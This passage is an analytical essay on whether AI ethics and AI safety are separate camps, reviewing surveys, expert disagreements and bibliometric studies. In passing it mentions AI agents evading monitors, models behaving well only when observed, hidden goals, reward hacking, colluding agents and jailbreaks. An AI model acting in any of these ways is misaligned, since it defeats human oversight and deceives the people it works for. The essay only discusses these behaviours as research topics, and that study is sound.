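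Richards and colleagues further claim that putting extinction first may impair work on known harms, but that the reverse is not true. This asymmetry doesn't follow from their premise that attention and money are finite, because a grant spent on research into biased software can't also be spent on studying loss of control.

### From the same cause to the same cure

A shared cause of AI harms justifies a shared remedy only if the remedy acts on that cause. Smoking, for example, causes both lung cancer and heart disease. Quitting lowers the risk of both, but removing a lung tumour does not treat heart disease.

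The health-care repair mostly did not address the underlying causes. The new target produced fairer scores, but it left Black patients with the same poor access to care that had distorted the old scores. It also did not show developers how to make AI in general behave as they intend. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus warned about such repairs in a 2020 comment in Nature, which Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)* reprints. If ethnic origin influences nearly every piece of information that a model uses, they wrote, an algorithmic solution would "paper over a system that needs fundamental change". More accurate predictive policing, for example, would leave many of the ethical problems of criminal justice in place.

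Researchers also disagree about what kind of cause to look for. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) treated accidents as open technical problems, which suggests that the remedy is more technical research. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared the earlier paper's vocabulary with real incidents. They found that it captured a range of the problems, but that a fuller explanation needed a "socio-technical" framing, one that includes the people and organisations around a system. Dobbe (2025) made the same criticism of the International AI Safety Report in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*.

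*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), whose title refers to a common measure of a model's accuracy, goes further and rejects the idea that specific technical solutions can make AI safe. It draws lessons from earlier disasters in complex systems and recommends senior safety staff, rewards for people who are habitually critical, honest reviews after near misses and processes that others can trace.

A government that accepted only one diagnosis would spend its money on very different remedies from one that accepted only the other. But Brauner and Chan name one technical cause and one institutional cause, so each diagnosis supports half of their argument, and the disagreement is not simply between AI ethics and AI safety.

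The argument is stronger for institutional causes than for technical ones. A safety officer with the power to delay a release could hold back a discriminatory hiring tool or an agent that evades its monitors. But that power is limited by what tests can reveal, and a system may behave well only when it is observed. On the technical side, the known repairs for biased predictions fall far short of the breakthroughs that Leike and Sutskever thought superintelligence would require.

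Sometimes a remedy for one kind of harm makes the other worse. Richards and colleagues give the example of rules against openly releasing AI models. These rules make sense if the aim is to stop an AI from spreading beyond human control, but they may also make AI companies less transparent and help a few become monopolies.

### What evidence would support the step

Brauner and Chan chose their examples to illustrate their argument, so the examples cannot test it. A large set of incidents sorted by cause would be a better start. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) does this for 1,331 AI incidents involving children. It pairs each type of harm with a primary failure, drawing on earlier work that separates technical failures, such as security flaws, from sociotechnical ones, such as bad incentives. It presents these pairings as documented associations, not causal claims.

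A similar collection of cases that included both discriminatory decisions and agents that escaped their controls could show whether the same failures recur in both. It would also need cases in which companies rushed a release and nothing went wrong. Otherwise, rushing might look like a cause only because it is common.

Evidence from changes in policy would be stronger. If several countries required independent testing, and both discrimination and loss-of-control incidents then fell further there than in similar countries without the rule, that would support the claim that the two harms have a common institutional remedy. If only discrimination fell, that would suggest that the causes, or at least the remedies, are different.

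Researchers could test the technical half of the argument by training some models to discriminate and others to pursue a forbidden goal while hiding it, then giving both to auditors who did not know which was which. If the same methods found and removed both faults, the argument would be much stronger. If the auditors found the bias but missed the hidden goal, experience with present harms would be poor preparation for the systems that AI safety researchers fear most.

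## People who hold both concerns, and divisions inside each camp

One person could worry about both discrimination and loss of control, even if the two had entirely separate causes. The two-camp story implies that few people do, and that almost everyone concerned about AI belongs to one camp or the other. *Views on AI aren't binary*, which Bristow and colleagues released in 2023 and revised in September 2024, is the fullest argument against both claims.

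### Nine disagreements instead of one

Bristow and colleagues worry about ideological sorting, in which people's opinions on many separate questions come to match those of one of two groups. Political scientists regard it as a risk factor for destructive conflict. Strong sorting leaves few people in each group who agree with the other side about something and can vouch for it, so stereotypes spread easily.

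They think that views on AI are less sorted than the press suggests, and they list nine questions on which people disagree:

- Will AI soon do most of the economically useful tasks that people do now?
- Can anyone quantify intelligence?
- Is recent generative AI a significant step change in ability?
- Is the concentration of power in AI companies antidemocratic?
- Can people steer a technology, or do competitive pressures fix its course?
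- Is there a global race to build the most advanced AI, and what follows if there is?
- Do AI companies benefit from attention to existential risk?
- How much control should individuals have over AI systems?
- Will openly released models pose a significant risk?

Someone could answer these questions in hundreds of combinations, but people's answers may still cluster. Americans could also combine opinions on taxes, guns and abortion in many ways, yet many end up close to one party's platform. Bristow and colleagues accept that the answers may correlate with the divide between ethics and safety, but reply that many people's combinations fit neither stereotype, and cite the economist Tyler Cowen and the investor Marc Andreessen.

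Cowen and Andreessen are odd examples, because the two-camp story is about people who are worried about AI. Cowen's article criticises the extinction statement, and Andreessen's essay is called *Why AI Will Save the World*. The two men do show that the debate about AI has more than two sides. Better counterexamples on Bristow and colleagues' list include security professionals, regulators and people in the "majority world", the poorer countries where most of humanity lives. Bristow and colleagues also reprint several maps of opinion with more than two poles, and say they know of no comprehensive one.

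### Four real differences and some vague similarities

Bristow and colleagues accept that the two fields really do differ in four ways. The most important difference is how likely they think AI agents are to escape human control. Safety researchers generally think that people will eventually be able to build agents that nobody can control, while ethicists think the chance of this is negligible for the foreseeable future. This disagreement affects many others, including how urgent the problem is, who should get funding and whether the other side is arguing in good faith.

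The fields also differ in their values. Safety research mostly expresses utilitarian values, which count everyone's interests equally, including those of future people, while ethics research gives priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens. The fields have separate origins and cultures, and many of their members have had little contact with each other. Finally, they disagree about how much developers can achieve. Ethicists expect developers to do something about social problems, although these are harder than technical ones, while safety researchers doubt that developers can solve even the technical problems.

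Bristow and colleagues' concession about uncontrollable agents weakens the case against the binary. If ethicists typically think the chance of such agents is negligible, then most ethicists don't hold both concerns, and the claim that each person belongs to one camp is roughly right about them. Bristow and colleagues give no figures for how many ethicists think this, so they may have conceded too much, but they can't show that they have.

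Their list of seven similarities includes some that almost anyone, including an AI company, could accept. Both sides want responsible development, input from many disciplines, and developers who anticipate unintended harm. Two other similarities are more informative. Both sides think technology companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously, and both fear that flaws built into today's systems will be hard to remove later. Both also support regulation and worry about competitive pressure, weak accountability and the difficulty of getting AI to do what people want.

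### How good is their evidence?

The press coverage and social media posts behind the stereotypes are no better evidence that the two fields are united than that they are divided.

Bristow and colleagues also withhold seven of their references to protect individuals and keep attention on the conflict as a whole. One of the seven is their example of an ethicist admitting that not all the excitement about AI is empty. Two others are their only citations for critics who reject bridging the divide. Bristow and colleagues "believe such views to be in the minority", but they give no count, and readers cannot look up the critics' reasons. Their motive is decent, but withholding the references leaves the paper's most contestable claim about people's attitudes without support that anyone can check.

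Their advice is easier to assess, since it doesn't depend on how many people already agree:

1. Build institutions in which separate teams handle separate concerns, so that neither has to win.
2. Bring people from many disciplines into joint projects.
3. Test contested claims empirically where possible.
4. Say so publicly when the other side is right.
5. Let the public take part in decisions, as the Collective Intelligence Project does in its "alignment assemblies".

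The third piece of advice applies to their own claim that the binary is false. Several research teams have asked the same people about both present harms and catastrophe.

### What surveys say about individuals

Surveys usually report averages, which can't show whether the same people hold both concerns. If half of a group scores bias at 100 and extinction at 0, and the other half does the reverse, the average for each is 50, the same as if everyone scored both at 50.

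*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) surveyed 1,100 people. On average, they thought it about equally risky for AI to escape human control within ten years (57.2 per cent on the risk scale) and for AI to decide on hiring, promotions and dismissals (58.0 per cent). We would expect similar averages if most people had both concerns, but also if half worried mainly about one and half mainly about the other, so the averages can't show how many people hold both.

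Correlations are more useful because they show whether people who rate one risk highly also rate another highly. In October 2023, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues asked AI experts and registered US voters to rate the likelihood and impact of 18 risks, from bias to extinction (*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, 2024). They analysed answers from 396 voters, and 118 of the 8,000 experts they emailed finished the survey. Both groups thought existential risks much less likely than economic or ethical ones, but more damaging.

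Gruetzemacher and colleagues looked for clusters of risks whose ratings correlated at more than 0.5. Experts who rated the impact of an AI takeover of government as high also tended to rate the impact of the collapse of civilisation as high (a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.74 among voters). None of the clusters they describe includes both bias and extinction. A weaker positive link could exist below their threshold, but even that would be ambiguous, because some people give high scores to everything. They write in their abstract that the findings point to balanced policies, "effectively nullifying the near-vs-long-term debate". The averages suggest that the public wouldn't welcome a policy that ignored either kind of risk, but they don't show whether the same individuals are concerned about both.

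*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of people who publish AI research. Of 1,345 respondents, 71 per cent thought that AI worsening economic inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern. On another question, 57.8 per cent of about 2,700 respondents gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome such as human extinction. If the two groups had similar views, at least 29 per cent of researchers held both concerns, since 29 per cent lacked the first and about 42 per cent lacked the second. If we use concern about false information (86 per cent) instead of inequality, the minimum is 44 per cent. The true figures are probably higher, because these minimums assume that no researcher lacked both concerns.

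So a large minority of AI researchers, at least, don't fit the claim that each person has only one concern. However, someone can give extinction a 5 per cent chance, which is a high risk, without working to prevent it. The respondents were also AI researchers in general, and presumably most of them belong to neither field.

In an experiment within the same survey, some respondents read a definition of AI safety research with four examples, and others read the same definition with a fifth example, work on reducing bias in AI models. Support for giving safety research more priority did not differ significantly between the two groups, and was 70 per cent in the combined sample. If AI researchers thought work on bias did not belong in safety research, the fifth example should have reduced support. Adding one example is a weak test, but the result suggests that the division matters less to AI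 researchers at large than to the people who argue about it.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found two clusters of belief, though they aren't the usual ethics and safety camps. Field emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience and got 111 replies. People in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can just turn off an AI that misbehaves. People in the other saw advanced AI as an agent that may develop a drive to preserve itself.

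Members of the "tool" cluster tended to want artificial general intelligence sooner, so they resemble enthusiasts more than critics of the industry. Field defined artificial general intelligence as AI better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists. The cluster might be mistaken for AI ethics because people in that field often object to describing software as an agent. Field did not ask about discrimination or other present harms, so his clusters don't show whether people who worry about those also worry about catastrophe. His sample also included only about ten safety researchers.

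Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, surveyed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Their factor analysis, a method that finds which answers vary together, separated existential from immediate risks. This means that people see the two as distinct, but it does not mean that they choose between them.

The claim that two camps cover everyone has less support. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each picked, from 24 areas, the three they were most concerned would cause harm by 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks appeared most often, but in only 26.8 per cent of the experts' lists. Next were power centralisation (23.5 per cent), disinformation (22.1 per cent), and loss of a shared sense of reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6 per cent each). If experts fell neatly into an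 ethics camp and a safety camp, we might expect bias and loss of control to lead, but most of the top concerns don't fit clearly in either camp. However, the 2030 limit probably reduced the votes for extinction.

The surveys are therefore strong evidence against the claim that AI researchers in general hold only one of the two concerns. For the two fields, the best test would be to give the same questionnaire to people at the main AI ethics conferences and people at safety organisations. Ideally it would ask about both probabilities and priorities, because someone can think extinction fairly likely and still believe their time is better spent working on bias in welfare software.

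### People who work on both

Some researchers clearly fit both fields. In June 2023 Alan Chan, an organiser of the extinction statement, was the lead author of *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, a paper at the conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis makes surveillance and misinformation part of the study of existential risk. Andrew Critch, a safety researcher, has criticised colleagues who dismiss harms short of extinction, and argued in 2024 that technical safety work isn't safe without a model of the society around it.

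People in the two camps were also in contact before the open letters. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) attacks the goal of building autonomous systems that outperform humans. Kate Crawford, a co-author, had called worry about an existential threat a distraction. Yet the acknowledgements include Critch and Allan Dafoe, who had defended Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence. Being thanked for comments doesn't imply agreement, but it does mean that the two sides were reading each other's drafts.

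Examples like these are easy to find, but they are weak evidence of how common such people are. Roytburg and Miller's network of papers has weak links between the fields, which suggests that authors who publish in both are a minority.

People outside research also combine the concerns. Matthew Butterick, a lawyer, helped bring the first lawsuits over the use of copyrighted work to train generative AI, and he now represents plaintiffs in eight such cases. He said in 2024 that a catastrophe from a failure of alignment was much more likely than one from a malevolent AI. Butterick (2026), in *Big AI to humanity*, says that this prediction is "ripening" and considers it plausible that an AI could hack its way out of its container. But he dislikes stories about rogue AI because he thinks they frighten people without pointing to realistic policy changes.

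People and organisations can also share a camp's concern but reject its philosophy. AlgorithmWatch considers long-term risks but criticises longtermism and effective altruism, which it thinks receive disproportionate resources because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions.

The camps' names are unreliable guides to what someone believes. *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, an essay by a founding research director of Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a researcher who said they did alignment, "not that crazy safety stuff". According to the essay, the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier. Around 2015, people worried about extinction adopted the broad term "AI safety" partly to make their work respectable. When others started using it for ordinary reliability, the people worried about extinction began to say "existential safety". A survey that asked people which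 camp they belonged to would therefore partly measure which words were in fashion.

### Divisions inside AI safety

People who agree that AI could cause human extinction disagree bitterly about whether to work for the companies building it. In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, to help Anthropic design the character of its Claude models. He explained the move in a post, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. One reader asked why he was comfortable accepting shares in the company, when he could lose a great deal of money if he judged a model unsafe to release. Carlsmith had written that he would arrange his finances so he could afford to leave, but admitted to "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives".

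Others think that no such arrangement is good enough. *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says its author will stop trying to persuade people paid by the industry and turn to the public instead. Some readers felt unfairly included in the criticism. One had given $30,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, and another pointed out that only 5 per cent of forum users in a survey wanted to accelerate that development.

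Some of the people asking for AI development to slow down work at the companies developing it. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement urging the White House to slow their companies down, according to Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026), which is hostile to effective altruism. Two months later OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that alignment was not keeping pace with capabilities. *AI 185 Preference Cascade* summarises his message as a need to cooperate and slow down.

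The argument about industry ties grew sharper as AI companies prepared to go public. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (AI Frontiers, 19 November 2026), Williams argues that the movement has become too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. He wants "humanists" to take the lead. Dan Hendrycks, who co-founded the Center for AI Safety, has written in the same magazine that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of a cosmos full of blissful AIs. Hendrycks and the people he criticises are mostly on the same side of the supposed divide between ethics and safety.

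The Trump administration has made the opposite accusation, attacking effective altruists for promoting AI "doom", as Forlini (2026) reports in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*. Both charges can be true, since someone can warn about a product and profit from it, but together they make it hard to treat effective altruism as one side in a simple fight.

Disagreements within a camp undermine the two-camp story when people side with members of the other camp against their own, as happens over industry money. Williams' complaint resembles one that Émile Torres (2026) makes in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*. Torres, who once worked at a centre for the study of existential risk, now calls effective altruism a dangerous cult and fears that Anthropic's share sale will bring it billions of dollars. Williams and Torres would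 probably disagree about most things, including how much to fear superintelligence, but they have the same opponent for a similar reason.

### Divisions inside AI ethics

People in AI ethics similarly disagree about whether to improve the industry's systems or oppose them. Obermeyer and colleagues took the first approach, working with a manufacturer to correct its health-care algorithm. Auditors who do this accept that hospitals will keep using software to rank patients, and try to make the ranking fair.

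Siddarth and colleagues object that the dominant vision of AI treats intelligence as something a machine has by itself, when it is social, and that this vision concentrates power and resources in an engineering elite. Lower error rates would not answer that objection. A perfectly fair hiring system owned by one company could make the concentration worse, because more employers would be willing to use it. Siddarth and colleagues prefer technology that helps people cooperate and create.

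Structural criticism doesn't always lead to refusal. *What if AI systems weren’t chatbots?* (2026) links chatbots to lost skills, neocolonial labour practices and environmental damage, and calls for resistance to the industry's convergence on them. But it also proposes chatbots that give users more control, alongside systems that don't hold conversations.

Kagan-Kans (2026), in *The left is missing out on AI*, criticizes much of the left for hating, mocking and ignoring AI all at once, and so leaving the debate about its future to the right. AI ethics overlaps with the political left but isn't the same thing, and a researcher who spends years auditing AI systems is not ignoring them. The criticism applies better to people who think the technology doesn't really work. If they are wrong, they will underestimate present harms as well as future ones, because software does more damage to a worker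 if it works well enough to replace her.

These quarrels make it hard to say what an alliance between the fields would involve. A fairness auditor and a researcher who tests models for deception could easily share a laboratory and a regulator. An ethicist who wants people to reject chatbots would have more in common with someone campaigning for a pause in AI development, though their reasons would differ, and neither partnership would unite the two camps.

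### Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's missing quadrant

Arvind Narayanan has often appeared on the ethics side of the dispute. He co-wrote the 2023 article with Lazar and Howard that questioned whether extinction from AI was an urgent priority. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, he and Sayash Kapoor argued that we should think of AI as a transformative technology like electricity or the internet, not as a separate species. By November 2026 his position fit neither the ethics stereotype nor the safety one.

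In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce STABL, a new non-profit research organisation, and describe its outlook with a chart. One axis shows how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and the other shows how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects, such as regulation, professional norms and the time organisations need to change.

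People who take only the technology seriously are "technological determinists", who expect superintelligence to overcome the bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues put many AI chief executives in this group, along with some of the industry's strongest critics, because both believe that AI's abilities decide everything, though the executives want to advance those abilities and the critics want to slow them. People who take only the bottlenecks seriously want AI to fit existing institutions. They often work to limit its adoption, and sometimes end up defending the status quo for its own sake.

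In medicine, for example, a determinist may claim that superintelligence will quickly cure nearly all diseases. A sceptic replies that AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptic about the trials and ask how to make them faster, for instance by doing more testing in computer simulations and redesigning the regulators.

They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, unlike the stereotypical ethicist. But they differ from the stereotypical safety researcher in treating alignment as only one defence among many, and they think the most neglected defence is resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and want to measure progress towards it.

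The chart shares a weakness with the stories it is meant to replace, because it sorts the most visible people into two opposed groups and puts its makers in the corner it presents as sensible. Kapoor and colleagues say that only a few people work in that corner, but they give no count. They also say there is a real polarisation between people who take the technology seriously and people who take the bottlenecks seriously.

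Their outlook also depends on how AI develops. They see a growing gap between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents produced. Lifland and colleagues' forecast of superhuman AI researchers in 2027 implies that this gap will close soon. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests with newer models. If the agents began to pass, their case for slow change would have to rest on institutions alone. For example, a clinical trial that follows patients for three years takes three years no matter how capable its designer is.

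## What studies of research papers and authors show

Research papers show what people in AI ethics and AI safety study and whom they work with, so they are more direct evidence of how far the fields overlap than surveys of AI researchers in general, which cannot settle the question. Two teams have analysed thousands of papers and reached conclusions that look incompatible. Roytburg and Miller call the schism between the fields "a structural reality" in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, published in a conference's proceedings in July 2026. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, writing in March 2026, say that "significant overlap already exists".

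Roytburg and Miller looked at who writes papers with whom, while Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at what the papers are about. Both conclusions could be true, because researchers can study the same problem without ever writing together. But both also depend on how the teams decided what counts as ethics or safety.

### How Roytburg and Miller sorted papers and people

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers that 12 conferences published between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning, five cover language technology, and three specialise in AI ethics or in secure and trustworthy systems. They compiled 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "red teaming", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "racial bias" and "deepfakes". For each paper that matched at least one keyword, they used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify the main topic as AI safety,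 AI ethics or neither from the title and abstract. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

They added the language model because the keywords matched too many irrelevant papers. In a test on papers they had labelled by hand, the safety keywords matched 41.3 per cent of papers that weren't about safety, and the ethics keywords matched 56 per cent of papers that weren't about ethics. The language model agreed with each of two human annotators on more than 90 per cent of 120 decisions.

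For the next step, however, Roytburg and Miller went back to the keywords and divided the number of safety keywords in each paper by the number of all keywords it matched. A paper with only safety keywords was "pure" safety, a paper with only ethics keywords was "pure" ethics, and anything in between was "mixed". The safety list, printed in their December 2025 preprint, includes "explainability", "testing" and "validation". A study of whether explanations help rejected loan applicants could therefore count as pure safety, and a fairness audit that mentions testing could count as mixed.

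They sorted authors in the same way, by combining the scores of each author's papers:

| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 44.6% | 45.9% | 9.5% |
| All authors | 46.5% | 35.1% | 18.3% |
| Authors with two or more papers | 27.0% | 22.0% | 51.0% |

Few papers combine AI ethics and AI safety, but half of the people who published more than once have worked on both. Someone who writes one paper only on safety and another only on ethics counts as having worked on both.

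The 51 per cent probably overstates how many authors do serious work in both fields, since a single stray keyword can get a specialist counted as "mixed". But stray keywords can't explain most of it. If people crossed between the fields only by writing mixed papers, about 18 per cent of authors with two papers would be mixed, and the share would reach 51 per cent only among authors with about seven papers each. Few authors can have written that many, because 78 per cent of all authors in the collection had only one.

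### A network of five authors

*Homophily in Complex Networks* (Saxena, Kumar and Meena, 2025) defines homophily as the tendency of people to connect with others like them. Roytburg and Miller measure it as the share of co-author links that join two people from the same group.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla write a paper about reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high score without doing what its makers wanted. Carla then writes a paper on biased hiring software with Dev, and Dev writes one on facial recognition with Ella. These papers create five co-author links: Ana–Ben, Ana–Carla, Ben–Carla, Carla–Dev and Dev–Ella. If we call Ana, Ben and Carla safety researchers and Dev and Ella ethicists, four of the five links are within a group, so homophily, the share of links within groups, is 80 per cent.

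Each group's figure is lower than the overall figure. Three of the four links that involve a safety researcher connect two safety researchers (75 per cent), and one of the two that involve an ethicist connects two ethicists (50 per cent). The link between Carla and Dev lowers both groups' figures but is counted only once in the overall total.

In the real network, which leaves out people with only one paper, overall homophily was 83.1 per cent. It was 73.5 per cent for safety researchers and 68.2 per cent for ethics researchers. If people in two groups of about this size had formed links at random, homophily would have been about 51 per cent, so researchers tended strongly to work within their own group.

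Some of that tendency comes from the method, though. Co-authors share a paper and therefore its keywords, which determine their labels. Suppose two people have each written two papers, one of them together, and a coin toss decided the subject of each paper. If we label each person by their more common subject and toss a coin to break each tie, the two will get the same label 62.5 per cent of the time, even though neither prefers one subject to the other.

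Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the authors' labels, which removes this effect from the comparison but not from the real figure. A fairer test would shuffle the papers' labels and then recompute each author's label.

### What happened to the mixed authors

Roytburg and Miller write that more than four in five collaborations are between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". Their own definitions rule this out. A pure safety author has no papers with ethics keywords, and a pure ethics author has none with safety keywords. The two can't have written a paper together, because it would need at least one keyword but could contain neither kind. If the network contained only pure authors, homophily would be 100 per cent.

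The reported figure is 83.1 per cent, so the remaining links must all involve at least one mixed author whom Roytburg and Miller had assigned to a side. Their percentages fit this reading. For every link between the groups, the safety figure of 73.5 per cent implies about 2.8 links inside safety, and the ethics figure of 68.2 per cent implies about 2.1 inside ethics. That puts about 4.9 of every 5.9 links inside a group, or 83.1 per cent. This matches the reported figure only if mixed authors do not form a third group.

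The paper does not state its rule for assigning authors to ethics or safety. The obvious rule would be to put each author on the side with more of their keywords. Someone whose work was 60 per cent safety and 40 per cent ethics would then count as a safety researcher, and any paper they wrote with someone with a similar mix would count as evidence that safety researchers collaborate mainly with each other.

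This choice strongly affects measured homophily. In the five-author example, Carla has written one safety paper and one ethics paper. Homophily is 80 per cent if we call her a safety researcher and 60 per cent if we call her an ethicist. If we put her in a separate mixed group, only the links between Ana and Ben and between Dev and Ella are within a group, and homophily falls to 40 per cent. Half of the authors in the real network are in Carla's position. The 83.1 per cent figure is therefore good evidence that people tend to write with others who lean the same way, but it does not show that most of them are specialists who avoid the other subject.

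Roytburg and Miller also built a network of papers, in which two papers are linked if they share an author. Homophily was lower there, at 71.2 per cent overall and only 46.5 per cent for safety papers, so most links from safety papers went to ethics papers. They attribute this to a small number of "bridge" authors who connect the two literatures. That may be part of the reason, but half of all authors with more than one paper are mixed, so the links may come from many authors.

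### How far apart the two groups are

Another way to measure separation is to count steps. In the example, Ana is three steps from Ella, through Carla and Dev. Roytburg and Miller found that 16.9 per cent of pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5 per cent when they shuffled the labels at random. (The 16.9 per cent has nothing to do with the 16.9 per cent of co-author links that cross between the groups. The two numbers just happen to match.)

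A table in the Roytburg and Miller preprint makes the gap look smaller:

| Pairs within this many steps | Safety–safety | Ethics–ethics | Safety–ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Five | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| Seven | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

At three steps, pairs of authors from different fields were the least likely to be connected. At five steps, an ethics author was more likely to reach a safety author than another ethics author. Ethics research seems to consist of many small groups with few links between them, so some of the distance between the fields is distance within ethics. At seven steps, the difference between same-field and cross-field pairs was no longer statistically significant.

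The 21.5 per cent benchmark is also hard to reconcile with this table. Shuffling labels among the same people does not change how many pairs are within five steps, so the benchmark should be close to the average for all pairs. That average would be about 18.5 per cent if the two groups had the same relative sizes as the pure authors, and it would reach 21.5 per cent only if about five in six authors were in safety. Perhaps the shuffled count included mixed authors, who have more papers and therefore more links, and the real count did not. With a benchmark of 18.5 per cent, the gap would be 1.6 percentage points instead of 4.6.

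### Whether a few people hold the fields together

Roytburg and Miller argue that the connection between the fields depends on a handful of people. They found the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety author and each ethics author, then counted how many chains ran through the authors with the most co-authors. They compared the result with two randomized versions of the network. One kept all the links but shuffled the authors' labels. The other kept each author's number of links but chose the co-authors at random.

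| Share of shortest chains that run through | Real network | Labels shuffled | Links randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| The top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| The top 5%, after removing the 200 best-connected authors | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

If we assign people to "safety" and "ethics" at random, the top 5 per cent carry 86.4 per cent of the chains, compared with 88.1 per cent under the actual grouping. The difference is statistically significant but very small. Any two groups of AI researchers would depend on the same well-connected people, presumably because senior researchers with many students have many co-authors.

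Roytburg and Miller say that removing the best-connected authors makes connectivity collapse much faster in the real network than in the random ones. But when they removed the top 5 per cent, connectivity fell by 37 percentage points in the real network, compared with 39 in the network with shuffled labels and 59 in the one with randomised links.

After Roytburg and Miller removed 100 authors, the share of chains running through the top 1 per cent was zero. The most likely explanation is that they had already removed everyone in that group, since 1 per cent of 4,564 authors is only about 46 people. The share is also zero in both random versions. The blogger bradleclerc, in *Closing the Gap*, concluded that connectivity between the communities drops to zero, but the remaining authors could still reach each other through other people.

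*What holds AI safety together?*, a study by social science PhD students, mapped the co-author network of 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025. The students found that this network also depended on a small group of researchers with several affiliations, and that the leading laboratories were surprisingly insular. They thought AI safety looked more like a "trading zone" between institutions than a unified field.

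One of Roytburg and Miller's results does support their view that well-connected people do more of the bridging. When they removed the 400 authors with the most co-authors, homophily rose from 83.1 to 90.7 per cent. But those authors had probably written more papers than average, which would have given them more chances to publish on both sides.

### How Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared topics

For ethics, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected all 1,770 papers from the field's two main conferences between 2018 and July 2025. For safety, they collected 1,780 papers. Of these, 383 came from their own earlier review, and the rest came from 35 laboratories and other organisations and from individual researchers. They used only titles and abstracts, and left out blog posts.

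They first used software to group words and papers that often occur together. Guided by the results, they listed 60 risks and 79 remedies for ethics, and 56 risks and 70 remedies for safety. One of them then read all 3,550 abstracts and gave each paper up to three categories, once from its own field's list and once from both lists combined. If a paper from an ethics conference got a category from the safety list, that was evidence of overlap.

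They highlight seven kinds of risk that both fields study:

| Shared risk | In ethics papers | In safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Models nobody can explain | Explanations that are missing or useless to the people affected | Understanding, monitoring and controlling what a model does |
| Misunderstood requirements and abilities | Failed communication between people and AI, and biases that appear only in use | Systems whose makers specify them wrongly |
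| Unreliable benchmarks | Whether outcomes are fair | Poor performance, misuse and abilities nobody can control |
| Weak governance | Who is liable and accountable | Whether systems stay technically reliable |
| Opaque data | Where the data came from, including copyrighted or abusive material | How data affects a model's abilities and what it memorises |
| Data that differs from the training data | Loss of fairness | Loss of performance |
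| Malicious use | Unethical commands and, more recently, jailbreaks | Jailbreaks and poisoned training data |

The fields also share at least five kinds of remedy. Researchers in both try to learn what people value and build it into AI systems, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call perhaps the most striking overlap. They also work on making systems resistant to attack and misuse, on the mathematics behind AI, on how people and AI interact, and on tools for explaining what models do. For example, ethics researchers use autoencoders, networks that compress a model's internal activity into simpler features, to find bias, and safety researchers use them to find out which concepts a model has learned.

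Other subjects belong almost entirely to one field. Only ethics papers dealt much with environmental inequality, software that manages workers, data collection without consent, and automated decisions that people cannot challenge. Only safety papers dealt much with AI that improves itself, AI agents that collude, and models whose written reasoning does not match how they reached their answer. Ethics researchers often include people affected by AI in their research, which safety researchers almost never do. Safety researchers monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found no ethics papers that did so.

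### How much overlap there is

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh base the seven shared risks on a chart of the most frequent cross-matches, in which a paper from one field received a category from the other field's list. Any two collections of AI papers would have a most frequent cross-match, so the chart alone doesn't show that the overlap is large. To judge that, we would need to know what share of all papers the cross-matches cover and how that share compares with the overlap between, say, AI ethics and computer security. The categories are also broad. Weak governance, for example, is a concern that almost anyone writing about AI could raise.

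The overlap between the fields is harder to judge because there was only one annotator. The annotator read the papers in random order, and the order of the categories also varied, which guards against some order effects. But nobody knows how often a second reader would have made the same choices. A paper about racist output from a language model could go under "toxicity", "jailbreaking" or both, and the apparent overlap depends on how the annotator classified such borderline papers.

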